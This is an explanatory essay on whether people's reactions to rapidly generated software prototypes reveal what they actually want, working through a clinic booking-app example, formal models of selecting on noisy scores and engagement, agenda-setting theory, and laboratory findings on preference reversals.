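# Do reactions to prototypes capture what users want? Stated requirements, revealed reactions and whose intent is optimized

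## Requirements, prototypes and reactions: the question

A team that builds a product for other people has to find out what they want. It can ask them to describe it before building anything, or it can build something, show it to them and watch what they do. Most software teams do some of both. AI systems that write working programs from a few sentences of instruction now let a team show people twenty alternatives in the time it once needed to agree on a document, and some teams choose among the alternatives based on people's responses. That procedure might find what people would want after thinking it over and living with the product, or it might find whatever catches their eye or suits the organisation that runs the procedure. Economists, psychologists, software engineers and AI researchers have each worked on part of this question, mostly without reference to one another.

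### Writing it down or trying it out

A *stated requirement* is a description, given before anyone sees a product, of what the product must do or be like. The international standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that "translates or expresses a need", along with its constraints and conditions. A team using stated requirements collects them, builds the product and checks it against the list. NASA divides the checking into verification and validation. Verification is proof that the product meets each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. Validation is proof that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, with typical users under realistic conditions. A product can pass verification and still fail validation if the requirements were wrong.

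The other approach starts from a *prototype*, a concrete version of a product that a team makes so that people can respond to it. The team collects *revealed reactions*, which are observable responses to the prototype, such as a choice, a click, a rating, a thumbs-up or continued use. Nobody has to say beforehand what the product is for. The team keeps the version that draws the best response and may then show people variations on it.

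Both approaches can use prototypes, however. ISO/IEC/IEEE lists prototyping, along with structured surveys, as a technique for identifying and documenting needs, and software teams used prototypes that way long before AI could write them. The approaches differ in how the team uses a reaction. In one, the team treats the reaction as a clue to a need, writes that need down and checks later versions against it, while in the other it judges the prototype by the reaction itself.

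A verdict of this kind covers only what people could see. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026), a paper on AI-made interface prototypes, draws on an account by Lim and colleagues in which a prototype filters a design, making some aspects concrete and leaving out the rest. Someone who tries a prototype for two minutes reacts to the aspects it includes. That reaction falls well short of validation in NASA's sense, even though it comes from a real user.

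### Cheap versions and vibe coding

When a team needs three months to build one version of a product, a wrong guess wastes three months, so it makes sense to argue on paper first. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, says in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that software planning developed this way because engineers' time was expensive. The team once wrote a six-month plan that was out of date by the third month. Now it builds a prototype, gets many of the company's own staff to use it and acts on their feedback. In *Product development in the agentic era*, another Anthropic account, Jess Yan adds that a specification can read elegantly and still fail when someone first tries to build on it, and that a working prototype now takes an afternoon.

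Other companies describe similar habits. Atlassian's *the future of product craft* recommends starting decisions from prototypes rather than documents, and gives one week as the time from idea through customer reaction to decision. Adobe Design's *From mockups to momentum* describes designers trying out working prototypes with live content before the product requirements are settled, but insists that a prototype does not replace production engineering. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026) reports that some product owners, who decide what a software team builds next, even generate clickable screens while talking with a customer. Anthropic, Atlassian and Adobe all sell AI tools, and their accounts describe a way of working without testing whether it gives users better products.

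The most extreme version of the practice is *vibe coding*. The name comes from a post on X by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, which Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, date to 2 February 2025. Karpathy described talking to a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots), accepting every change it proposed and forgetting "that the code even exists". In the strict sense, vibe coding means building software by telling an LLM in ordinary language what to make, trying the result and asking for changes. The developer reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects the output mainly for how it behaves. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, a review of 266 sources, also give a minimum definition, in which the developer expresses intent mainly in natural language and the model writes and revises the code in response,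 regardless of how closely anyone reads it. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, would reserve the name for the strict sense and use "agentic programming" where an LLM writes all the code but programmers still review it.

The strict sense is the relevant one for reactions because its acceptance test is a reaction. The developer sees the program run and either likes it or asks for something else. This test can miss faults that do not show on the screen. Fowler warns of security holes and of errors that the user may never notice.

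Vibe coding also makes it harder to tell where the intention comes from. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) uses "intent mediation" to mean the translation of a person's goals into something a computer can execute. In a conventional programming language, the developer has to spell out the goal in formal instructions, whereas an LLM infers it from loose wording and supplies the rest. Someone who asks for "a booking app" gets one with a rule about how far ahead people may book, whether or not they had a view on it. One of Sarkar and Drosos's research questions was therefore whether vibe coders arrive with a formed intention or develop one during the exchange, with the AI filling gaps.

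### A clinic and twenty booking apps

Suppose too many patients at a clinic miss their appointments. Doctors sit idle while other people wait weeks for a slot. The manager wants a booking app to reduce missed appointments and asks a developer for options. The developer types a short prompt into an LLM and by evening has twenty working apps. One asks patients to confirm two days ahead. One makes the "cancel" button as large as the "book" button. Another lets patients book in two taps and does nothing else.

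For a week the manager hands a tablet to patients in the waiting room, lets each flick through the apps for a few minutes and asks them to tap their favourite. The two-tap app gets the most votes, and the clinic adopts it.

The manager acted reasonably and the patients answered the manager's question honestly, but no step of the procedure measured missed appointments. The sample was also skewed, because people in a waiting room have turned up for their appointments. The votes therefore don't show whether the winning app would reduce missed appointments. It could reduce them if quick booking makes it easy to move an appointment that no longer suits, or increase them if people book more casually when booking takes so little effort.

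### Whose intent?

If someone asks whose wishes the clinic's new app embodies, there are four candidates.

**The user on reflection.** A *considered goal* is what a person would endorse wanting after learning the relevant information, using the product and reflecting. A forgetful patient who has missed a scan and waited two months for another might well want the app that sends repeated reminders. This is a working definition, and philosophers dispute whether such goals exist in a settled form and whether they deserve priority.

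**The user in the moment.** A *momentary impression* is how an option strikes a person on first or brief exposure. The same patient's momentary impression may favour a different app. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, use a small calculation to show how a person can plan to do a chore and then put it off. The chore takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units one period later, and the person counts everything that is not immediate at half its value. In advance, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so the chore is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to do it. When the day comes, the effort is immediate and counts in full, so the chore is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person puts it off. Setting up reminders in a booking app could easily be a chore of this kind. The plan and the postponement are both choices, and choices alone do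 not settle which should count.

**Whoever generates the options** limits patients to the *option set*, the alternatives they are shown. If none of the twenty apps offers a cancelled slot to the next person in the queue, voting can't produce that feature. The developer's prompt, the LLM's training and the manager's decision to show these twenty all shaped the set. So did the *choice architecture*, the way someone selects, orders, describes and displays the options. None of this requires a hidden agenda, but a developer who also sells text-message reminders could make sure that all twenty apps use them.

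**Whoever picks the evaluation metric**, the measure an organisation uses to decide which version wins, can influence the result. The manager used favourite votes. A supplier who earns a fee per booking would rather count bookings, and a company that sells advertising might count *engagement*, which is measured use such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Each of these metrics could lead to a different winner from the same twenty apps. Choosing the metric does not guarantee the desired result, though, since the manager chose votes but wanted something else. Even "fewer missed appointments" needs care as a metric, because the raw number also falls if the app is so awkward that fewer people book.

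One app could satisfy all four candidates, in which case the clinic has no problem. But the clinic can't tell from the vote count whether the candidates agree.

"User" is also ambiguous, because the person who reacts to a prototype, the person who pays and the person who lives with the result may be three different people. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguishes the acquirer, who buys a system, from the end user, and also lists operators, maintainers and regulators as stakeholders. At the clinic, the patients react and the clinic pays. The result also affects the receptionist who handles the complaints and the patient whose appointment comes three weeks later because someone else missed theirs. On Fung's team, the first people to react are employees of the company that makes the product, and their tastes may differ from those of its customers.

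### Three views of a preference

The clinic's vote relies on what economists call *revealed preference*, the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. It is usually contrasted with *stated preference*, what people say they prefer when asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) applies both terms to social media, where a feed infers a reader's tastes from past behaviour, but the reader may describe quite different tastes in an interview. The distinction between stated and revealed preferences does not exactly match the one between requirements and reactions, because a patient who rates an app out of ten is both reacting to a prototype and stating a preference.

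Revealed preference is a more reliable guide for some choices than for others. Beshears and colleagues contrast it with *normative preference*, which represents a person's actual interests. A ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a preference that others should respect, but a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may be revealing confusion about risk. Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that make revealed and normative preferences more likely to differ: passive acceptance of a default, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose drawbacks and benefits come at different times. The waiting-room vote meets at least two of these conditions, because the patients had never used any of the apps and had twenty to compare. For reminders and confirmations it also meets a third, because the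 bother comes first and the benefit weeks later.

Both camps assume that the preference existed before anyone looked for it. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering or choosing, so it depends partly on how the question or options are presented. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* borrows an analogy from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". If patients are like the third umpire, they had no preferred app for the manager to discover. The tablet, the order of the apps and the request for a favourite helped form their preference.

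Two techniques use reactions on a much larger scale than a waiting room allows. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to existing versions of a product and compares their behaviour, so that developers can choose between the versions. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) changes what an AI model will produce next by training it towards outputs that people rate or choose as better. Developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict human ratings or reactions, and use its scores to guide the first model's training.

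### Evidence that could answer the question

The manager could learn more by asking patients again after three months of use, when their *satisfaction* would rest on experience they lacked in the waiting room. Satisfaction is still an imperfect guide, because patients who gave up on the app are hard to reach and those who stayed may have got used to its faults. *Regret* is a better test in one respect, because it involves a comparison. A patient can be content with the two-tap app and still wish, on seeing the other nineteen again, that the clinic had bought a different one.

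*Consistency across displays* helps show whether patients had a stable preference. The manager could shuffle the order, show the apps in pairs, or change the colours but not the functions. Slovic sets out the principle that a preference should not depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or on the method of asking (procedure invariance). If the two-tap app wins under one arrangement and loses under another, the arrangement partly determined the choice. A stable result proves less than an unstable one, because patients might prefer the prettiest icon every time.

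The remaining test is *performance against goals recorded beforehand*. Before generating anything, the manager could have written down that the share of booked appointments that patients miss should fall within six months, and then run an A/B test between the two-tap app and the one that asks for confirmation. Atlassian, though enthusiastic about prototypes, similarly advises teams to define "good" and "failure" before they start work on AI features. The weakness of this test is that the recorded goal is a stated requirement, which can be mistaken. Suppose that patients who have used the app for a while come to care most about seeing the same doctor each time, and the clinic changes course to suit them. The project has then moved away from its original goal, but the clinic cannot tell from its missed-appointment figures whether it followed a passing impression or learned what its patients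 needed. It would help to know whether patients still hold the new view months later, and whether they hold it however the clinic words the question.

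## Formal models of selecting what people react to

The clinic's manager chose one app out of twenty by counting favourites. The developer could have made two hundred almost as easily. A wider choice sometimes serves patients better, and we can use mathematical models to work out when. In all the models below, people react honestly, so any bad outcome must have a cause other than their answers.

### Choosing the winner on a noisy score

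In this model, an app's G is its fit with patients' considered goals, and its M is its momentary appeal, meaning everything else that makes someone tap it after two minutes, such as a pretty icon. The reaction to the app is R = G + M. All three are measured relative to the average of the apps the developer could generate, so an app with G = 0 has average fit. Suppose G has a standard deviation (sd, the typical distance from the average) of 1 and M has an sd of 2, so that apps differ more in appeal than in fit.

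The manager picks the app with the highest R. If G and M are jointly normal, which roughly means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them, the winner of n apps has

expected G = [Cov(G, R) / sd(R)] × E(n).

E(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for ten draws, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. The covariance, Cov(G, R), is positive if apps that fit patients' goals better also tend to draw better reactions. It equals sd(G)² + c × sd(G) × sd(M), where c is the correlation between G and M. The winner's reaction lies about E(n) standard deviations above the average, and each of those standard deviations adds Cov(G, R)/sd(R) to the winner's expected G. This formula for the winner's G goes back to the statisticians David and Galambos, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme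 Order Statistics* (2020) restates it for use in a search algorithm.

If usefulness and appeal are independent, the covariance is 1 and sd(R) is √5, or 2.24, so each standard deviation of reaction raises expected G by 0.45. The best of ten apps then has an expected G of 0.69 and the best of a hundred has 1.12, so more prototypes help, but slowly. With the clinic's twenty apps, the winner's expected G is 0.84, compared with 1.87 if the manager could see G directly. Four fifths of the winner's lead in the vote comes from momentary appeal, and in nearly one vote out of five the winner is worse than the average app.

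Assuming independence is optimistic for a booking app. A screen that asks patients to confirm their appointment makes the app slower to use in the waiting room, but it may also stop them forgetting the appointment. Features like this raise G and lower M, which makes c negative.

| Correlation between G and M | Best of 10 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| −0.3 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
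| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.31 |

At c = −0.6 the covariance is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and each extra prototype makes the expected winner slightly worse. The sign changes where c = −sd(G)/sd(M), which is −0.5 here. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, derive the same threshold for jointly normal variables, but for a selector who accepts everything above a cutoff rather than a single winner. Picking an app at random gives an expected G of 0, so in the bottom row the vote leaves patients only 0.23 worse off than no selection. Their larger loss is the 1.87 that a better measure could have found.

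Repeating the vote makes the gain or loss in G larger. Suppose the developer makes twenty variations on the winner, holds another vote and keeps repeating these steps. If each batch varies around the previous winner in the same way as the first batch varied around the average, five rounds add about 4.2 to G when c is 0 and subtract about 1.2 when c is −0.6.

The manager may be able to do more about the spread of M than about its correlation with G. Perhaps a week's use of each app would wear off some of the novelty and halve sd(M) to 1. With c still at −0.6, the expected G of the best of twenty would rise from −0.23 to 0.84, because the threshold would move to −1 and any imperfect correlation is above that. Lu and Smits prove more generally, without assuming normal distributions, that shrinking the error never makes the accepted group worse if the selector accepts a fixed share of the options.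 With a fixed pass mark, however, some added noise can raise the average quality of the options that pass, because some that were only just good enough now fail. This can happen when the error is normal and independent of value, and more than about 80% of options would pass on their true merits. The total loss from mistaken decisions still grows, so a team that keeps every change scoring above some bar can't judge its method by the average quality of what it kept.

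Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach a more favorable result than the bottom row of the table because they assume that the goal varies more than the error. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Under their assumption, and with normal variables, selecting more strictly on the score keeps raising the goal whatever the correlation. But among the highest-scoring options, the score and the goal become almost uncorrelated. So the gap in votes between the clinic's two leading apps would be a poor guide to which is better, even if both were good.

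### Rare and enormous appeal

Momentary appeal need not follow a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Suppose votes track G perfectly except that one app in fifty includes a gimmick, such as a game to play in the waiting room, which adds 10 to R and nothing to G. An app with the gimmick wins whenever there is one. Among ten apps, there is an 18% chance that at least one has the gimmick, and the winner's expected G is 1.27. Among a hundred apps, the chance rises to 87% and the winner's expected G falls to 0.79.

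If the distribution of gimmicks is heavy-tailed, a larger set keeps turning up bigger ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses selecting options that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected options tends to the average without selection, an outcome the paper calls "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

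Stricter selection can bring real improvement before results return to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, drew the goal uniformly between 0 and 1 and gave the error a power-law tail, which makes very large errors rare but not vanishingly so. As selection became stricter, the expected value of the goal rose, peaked and then fell to where it had started. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyzed the case closest to the clinic's, picking one winner from n options when true value has a ceiling. With independent normal errors, increasing n keeps helping. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, the benefit levels off, and with truly heavy tails the winner eventually becomes no better than a random pick.

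The downturn may appear only when there are many options. Gui and colleagues simulated six bell-shaped error distributions with progressively lighter tails and up to 512 options. For the four with the heaviest tails, the winner's true value began to fall before 512 options at every correlation they tried. For the one with the lightest tails, it was still rising at 512. They also prove that a trial cannot rule out a downturn at larger numbers of options than it tested. A healthy relation between votes and usefulness across twenty apps is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with two thousand.

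If the error is independent of the goal, heavy tails can at worst make the winner no better on average than a random pick. The winner can be worse than a random pick only if error and goal are related, but they don't have to be correlated. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are normal but vary most among bad options, the highest scores come from bad options that got lucky, and the winner can be worse than average. At the clinic, this could happen if the apps that do least also differ most in how charming they look. In one simulated case where adding options made the winner worse, the score's ranking accuracy was still 0.83. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but still drives the expected goal down without limit because its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst.

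Gui and colleagues examined real sets of AI-generated answers, with trained reward models as the judges, and found that such downturns were rare and occurred only in code generation. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that for one family of heavy-tailed scores the expected top score among n options grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits how inflated the winning score can get, but it doesn't guarantee that the winning option is good. None of these studies measured how people's first impressions of software are distributed.

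The models so far also assume that a person's taste stays fixed during selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop this assumption in a small simulation of a recommender that gradually pulls the user's taste towards what it has already shown. Their measure of satisfaction gave the user's original taste ten times its real weight, so it underestimated this pull. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while another candidate had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a warning, not as evidence about real platforms, but it raises the question of what happens within a person whose reactions and goals disagree.

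### A user of two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will take it away. A host who goes only by the guest's behaviour will refill it. They assume that their online platform, like the host, means well, so that any harm comes from treating behaviour as preference rather than from a wish to sell advertising.

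The model treats a user looking through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. Each item has a probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness", of triggering system 1, so that the user goes straight on to the next item. System 2 is forward-looking, and its judgement represents the considered goal. After each item, system 2 still has a use for more with probability q, and has had enough for this session with probability 1 − q. While system 2 still has a use for items, each is worth v̄ on average. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

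A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is getting something out of the items. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each yields a net v̄ − W. Then system 2 is done, but the user can leave only when an item fails to grip system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those bring no value and still cost W each. Adding up the phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

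net utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 foresees all this before the session starts. If the expected net utility is negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

If W = 1, q = 0.8 and v̄ = 1.6, the first phase lasts five items and yields 5 × 0.6 = 3. Suppose the platform then makes its items more moreish and changes nothing else.

| p | Items per session | Net utility |
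|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (no visit) | 0 |

An analyst who sees only the middle column observes steady improvement until the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if only p varies, sessions are longest at the setting where the user gains nothing from visiting. They compare the user's abrupt departure to going "cold turkey".

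Session length would also have risen to eight items if the platform had kept p at 0 and found material that held system 2's interest for longer, with q = 0.875. The user would then have gained 4.8 per session instead of 0. In both cases, an A/B test against the original version would show sessions growing from five items to eight, so the platform could not distinguish the two changes by session length alone.

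The combinations of p, q and v̄ that the platform can reach, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the *content manifold*, therefore matter as much as what it measures. The platform adjusts features it can see, such as topic or video length, without seeing how p, q and v̄ change. Some changes that raise engagement help the user and others harm the user, and continuing the same change can help at first and then harm. Suppose that more gripping items are also somewhat better, so that v̄ = 1.6 + 0.8p, with q and W as before. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from five items to six and net utility rises from 3 to 4. As p rises further, sessions keep lengthening, to about eleven and a half items at p = 0.87, but net utility falls to zero. A platform that checked early on would find that longer sessions meant happier users, but would be wrong to keep relying on that result.

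Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement and utility can have different maxima for only two reasons. Either the most engaging content is more moreish than the best content, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen without impulsiveness. For example, with p = 0, a set of instructional videos with q = 0.8 and v̄ = 1.6 gives five items and a net utility of 3, while a padded version with q = 0.9 and v̄ = 1.2 gives ten items and a net utility of 2. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility.

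A platform can learn more by asking users how many items they want to see. If they say five and then see eight, the three extra items imply p = 0.75. Researchers have looked for gaps of this kind on real feeds. Trying to eliminate unwanted items would be a mistake, though. In the example where gripping items are also better ones, the user does best at p = 0.5, which includes one unwanted item per session. A count of zero also doesn't show that a user is well served, since a user who never visits sees no unwanted items.

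The quitting result assumes that system 2 correctly estimates what a visit will bring. A user who underestimated p would keep coming back despite being worse off than if they stayed away, and the platform would record this as loyalty. The model also draws items independently from an unchanging pool and does not let p grow with use, so it leaves out the way an addictive substance changes the person who takes it. Users will differ in W and quit at different points, so a platform with many users would probably lose them gradually instead of all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues also count only system 2's utility as the person's own, which some philosophers would dispute.

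### What it costs to steer the system

A user who understands all this could ignore tempting items until the algorithm stops offering them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much patience that takes. In this model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm is optimized for long engagement and infers the user's type from each acceptance or refusal.

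One of Shirali's examples is a person who puts on music while working. Calm music would serve the listener best, but they are also a fan of a singer whose songs hold their attention for longer and distract them from work. Say that a calm recommendation is worth 10 to the listener and one of the singer's is worth 8. Many other users really do want the singer, so the algorithm plays the singer by default. By refusing once, the listener gives up 8 now and gets 10 instead of 8 at every later step. Let γ be the weight that the listener puts on the next step relative to the present one. Accepting the singer for ever is worth 8/(1 − γ), and refusing once is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so refusal pays only if γ exceeds 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to be longer than

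value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting one).

Here that is 10/(10 − 8) = 5 steps. It would be 10 steps if the singer's songs were worth 9 to the listener, and 2 if they were worth 5. Steering is hardest when the temptation is nearly as good as the alternative, although the listener then has less to gain from it. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, so the algorithm cannot distinguish that listener from a fan who wants nothing else.

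This condition applies to people whose tastes are uncommon among the platform's users. If enough listeners wanted calm music and would refuse the singer, the algorithm would offer calm music from the start. Other people's reactions therefore partly determine how much work a person must do to get what they want.

A low-effort way to object makes the job easier. Suppose the listener can press a "not interested" button that takes 1 unit of effort, and the singer's songs hold attention twice as long as the calm ones. The listener can then press the button to signal distaste and still play some of the singer's music, and the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button works partly because pressing it takes effort, so people who like the singer have no reason to press it.

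Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves and responds optimally. The formula also comes from a special case with only two kinds of item. A person flicking through prototypes in a waiting room meets none of these conditions. They don't know what the apps are worth to them, and they have no later rounds in which a refusal could benefit them.

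### Whoever sets the alternatives

In the models so far, either someone who wants to serve users misreads their reactions, or an algorithm pursues engagement. Political economists have studied a simpler problem, in which the reactions are accurate and the person choosing has no inner conflict, but someone else decides which options to offer. In the classic treatment, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), a single agenda setter makes a proposal and voters can only accept it or keep what they have.

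The clinic's possible apps can be scored from 0 to 100 by how persistently they send text-message reminders. On reflection, patients would like 40. The present system sends hardly any reminders and scores 10. A supplier who earns a fee per message would like 75. Patients prefer whichever option is closer to 40, and they say so truthfully. Because the present system is 30 points from their ideal, they will accept any app between 10 and 70. The supplier offers one at 69, and patients choose it because it is 29 points from their ideal instead of 30. The new app is only 6 points from the supplier's ideal, but it leaves patients almost as badly off as before.

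The result is the same when patients disagree. If five patients with ideals of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 vote by majority, the patient at 40 has the deciding vote, and the proposal at 69 passes three votes to two.

The worse the present system is for patients, the further the supplier can move the replacement from what they want. If the present system were at 40, patients would reject every change. If it were at 30, they would accept nothing above 50. If it were at 0, they would accept anything up to 80, so the supplier could get the 75 it wants.

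Showing more prototypes does not by itself solve the problem. If the supplier replaces the single offer with twenty apps spaced evenly between 65 and 75, patients pick the one at 65, which is 25 points from their ideal but beats the present system. The supplier can then truthfully report that patients chose freely from twenty alternatives and preferred the app with the fewest reminders, even though an additional app at 40 would have beaten all twenty. The range of the options matters much more here than their number. A developer whose prompt happens to produce twenty similar apps has the same effect on the vote, except that the result shifts towards what the generator tends to produce instead of what profits a supplier.

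These results depend on the proposer alone deciding which options are offered. If patients could add an option, or if a rival who wanted fewer reminders could make a counter-offer, competition would move the outcome back towards 40. The supplier must also be able to make the offer final, because patients who expected a better proposal next month might turn down the app at 69 and wait.

The supplier also needs to know what patients will accept, and testing prototypes to find out can leave the patients worse off, even when the test measures their preferences correctly. Suppose the present system is at 10 and the supplier knows only that the patients' ideal is either 35 or 45, with equal probability. Patients at 35 accept nothing above 60, while patients at 45 accept up to 80. If the supplier offers 75, its own ideal, the offer passes half the time and otherwise leaves the system at 10, an average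 of 32.5 points from that ideal. An offer of 60 is certain to pass and leaves the supplier 15 points away, so a cautious supplier offers 60. Now suppose the supplier first tests a few prototypes on patients and learns which ideal they have. If it is 35, the supplier still offers 60. If it is 45, the supplier offers 75 because it now knows the patients will accept it, and they end up 30 points from their ideal instead of 15.

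## Laboratory experiments on how preferences form

In the reminder example, the supplier could learn the patients' ideal by testing prototypes because the patients already had one and the prototypes didn't change it. Psychologists and economists have tested assumptions of this kind for half a century, mostly on students and with gambles, household goods and imaginary purchases. If people bring a settled preference to a choice, rewording the question or adding an option that nobody wants should not change their answer. Such changes often do affect the answer, though one of the best-known effects weakens when people can see or taste what they are choosing.

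### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately. Someone with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

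| Participants and method | Chose the safer bet | Of those choices, long shot got the higher price | Of long-shot choices, safer bet got the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 53% | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 57% | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness alone would not produce such lopsided reversals, and the 14 students who played for money had ample opportunity to be careful. They saw each pair three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. Afterwards, the experimenter pressed eleven of them to resolve their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter showed how someone could take their winnings by repeatedly selling them one bet, swapping it for the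 other and buying that one back. Two refused to change either answer and insisted that both were what they felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the experiment with buying prices, the more the long shot's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55 across the 49 pairs). The difference in prizes had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses affected choices but not prices.

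The effect has replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) but reproduced it with real payments. Asking people to pick a favourite prototype may produce a different winner from asking what each one is worth. At the clinic, asking about price would probably favour an app that displays the missed-appointment fee it could save.

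Preference reversals may not be due only to whether people are asked to choose or to price, because people usually see bets side by side when choosing but one at a time when pricing. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated the effects of task and presentation in two experiments. People favoured the riskier bets when they saw each bet alone, whether they were choosing or pricing, and the safer bets when they saw them together.

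### Compared together, used alone

How prototypes are displayed matters because a team usually shows them side by side, while a person who adopts one uses it without the others. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) kept the question constant and changed only whether people saw the options together or separately. In one study, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

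Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200 respectively, according to a later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. The more experienced candidate's $2,000 lead among students who saw both could be due to chance, but the shift in the gap between the two groups of students was much too large to be.

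Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Students knew what a 4.9 GPA meant, but had little idea whether ten KY programs was a lot. A study of CD changers tested this with 202 students. One machine held 5 discs and had less sound distortion, and the other held 20 and had more. Half of the students also learned the usual range of distortion on the market, which made distortion easier to judge. The table gives the average price students were willing to pay.

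| Display | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Together | $228 | $204 |
| Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Together, range known | $222 | $186 |
| Alone, range known | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once students knew the range. A team could likewise tell people, for example, how many taps a booking normally takes.

Comparison sometimes clearly helps. In a study by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one, while people who saw both valued the 8 ounces more. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large replication project by Richard Klein and colleagues, reproduced another version of the effect, in which a $45 scarf seems a more generous gift than a $55 coat. The effect was at least as large as in the original study.

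Comparing options can also mislead people. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper choosing between attractive loudspeakers and ugly ones that sound slightly better. In the shop the difference in sound is obvious, so the shopper buys the ugly pair. At home the shopper has no other pair to compare the sound with, but can still see that the speakers are ugly.

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, tested this idea on 243 students in China. Some students chose between writing about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one, and 65% chose the failure. Other students received one option without knowing about the alternative, and rated their experience from −4 to 4. The success group averaged 2.41 and the failure group −0.71. When instructed to pick whatever would make other students happiest, 65% also chose the failure, which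 suggests that the choosers didn't simply want chocolate more than they wanted to feel good.

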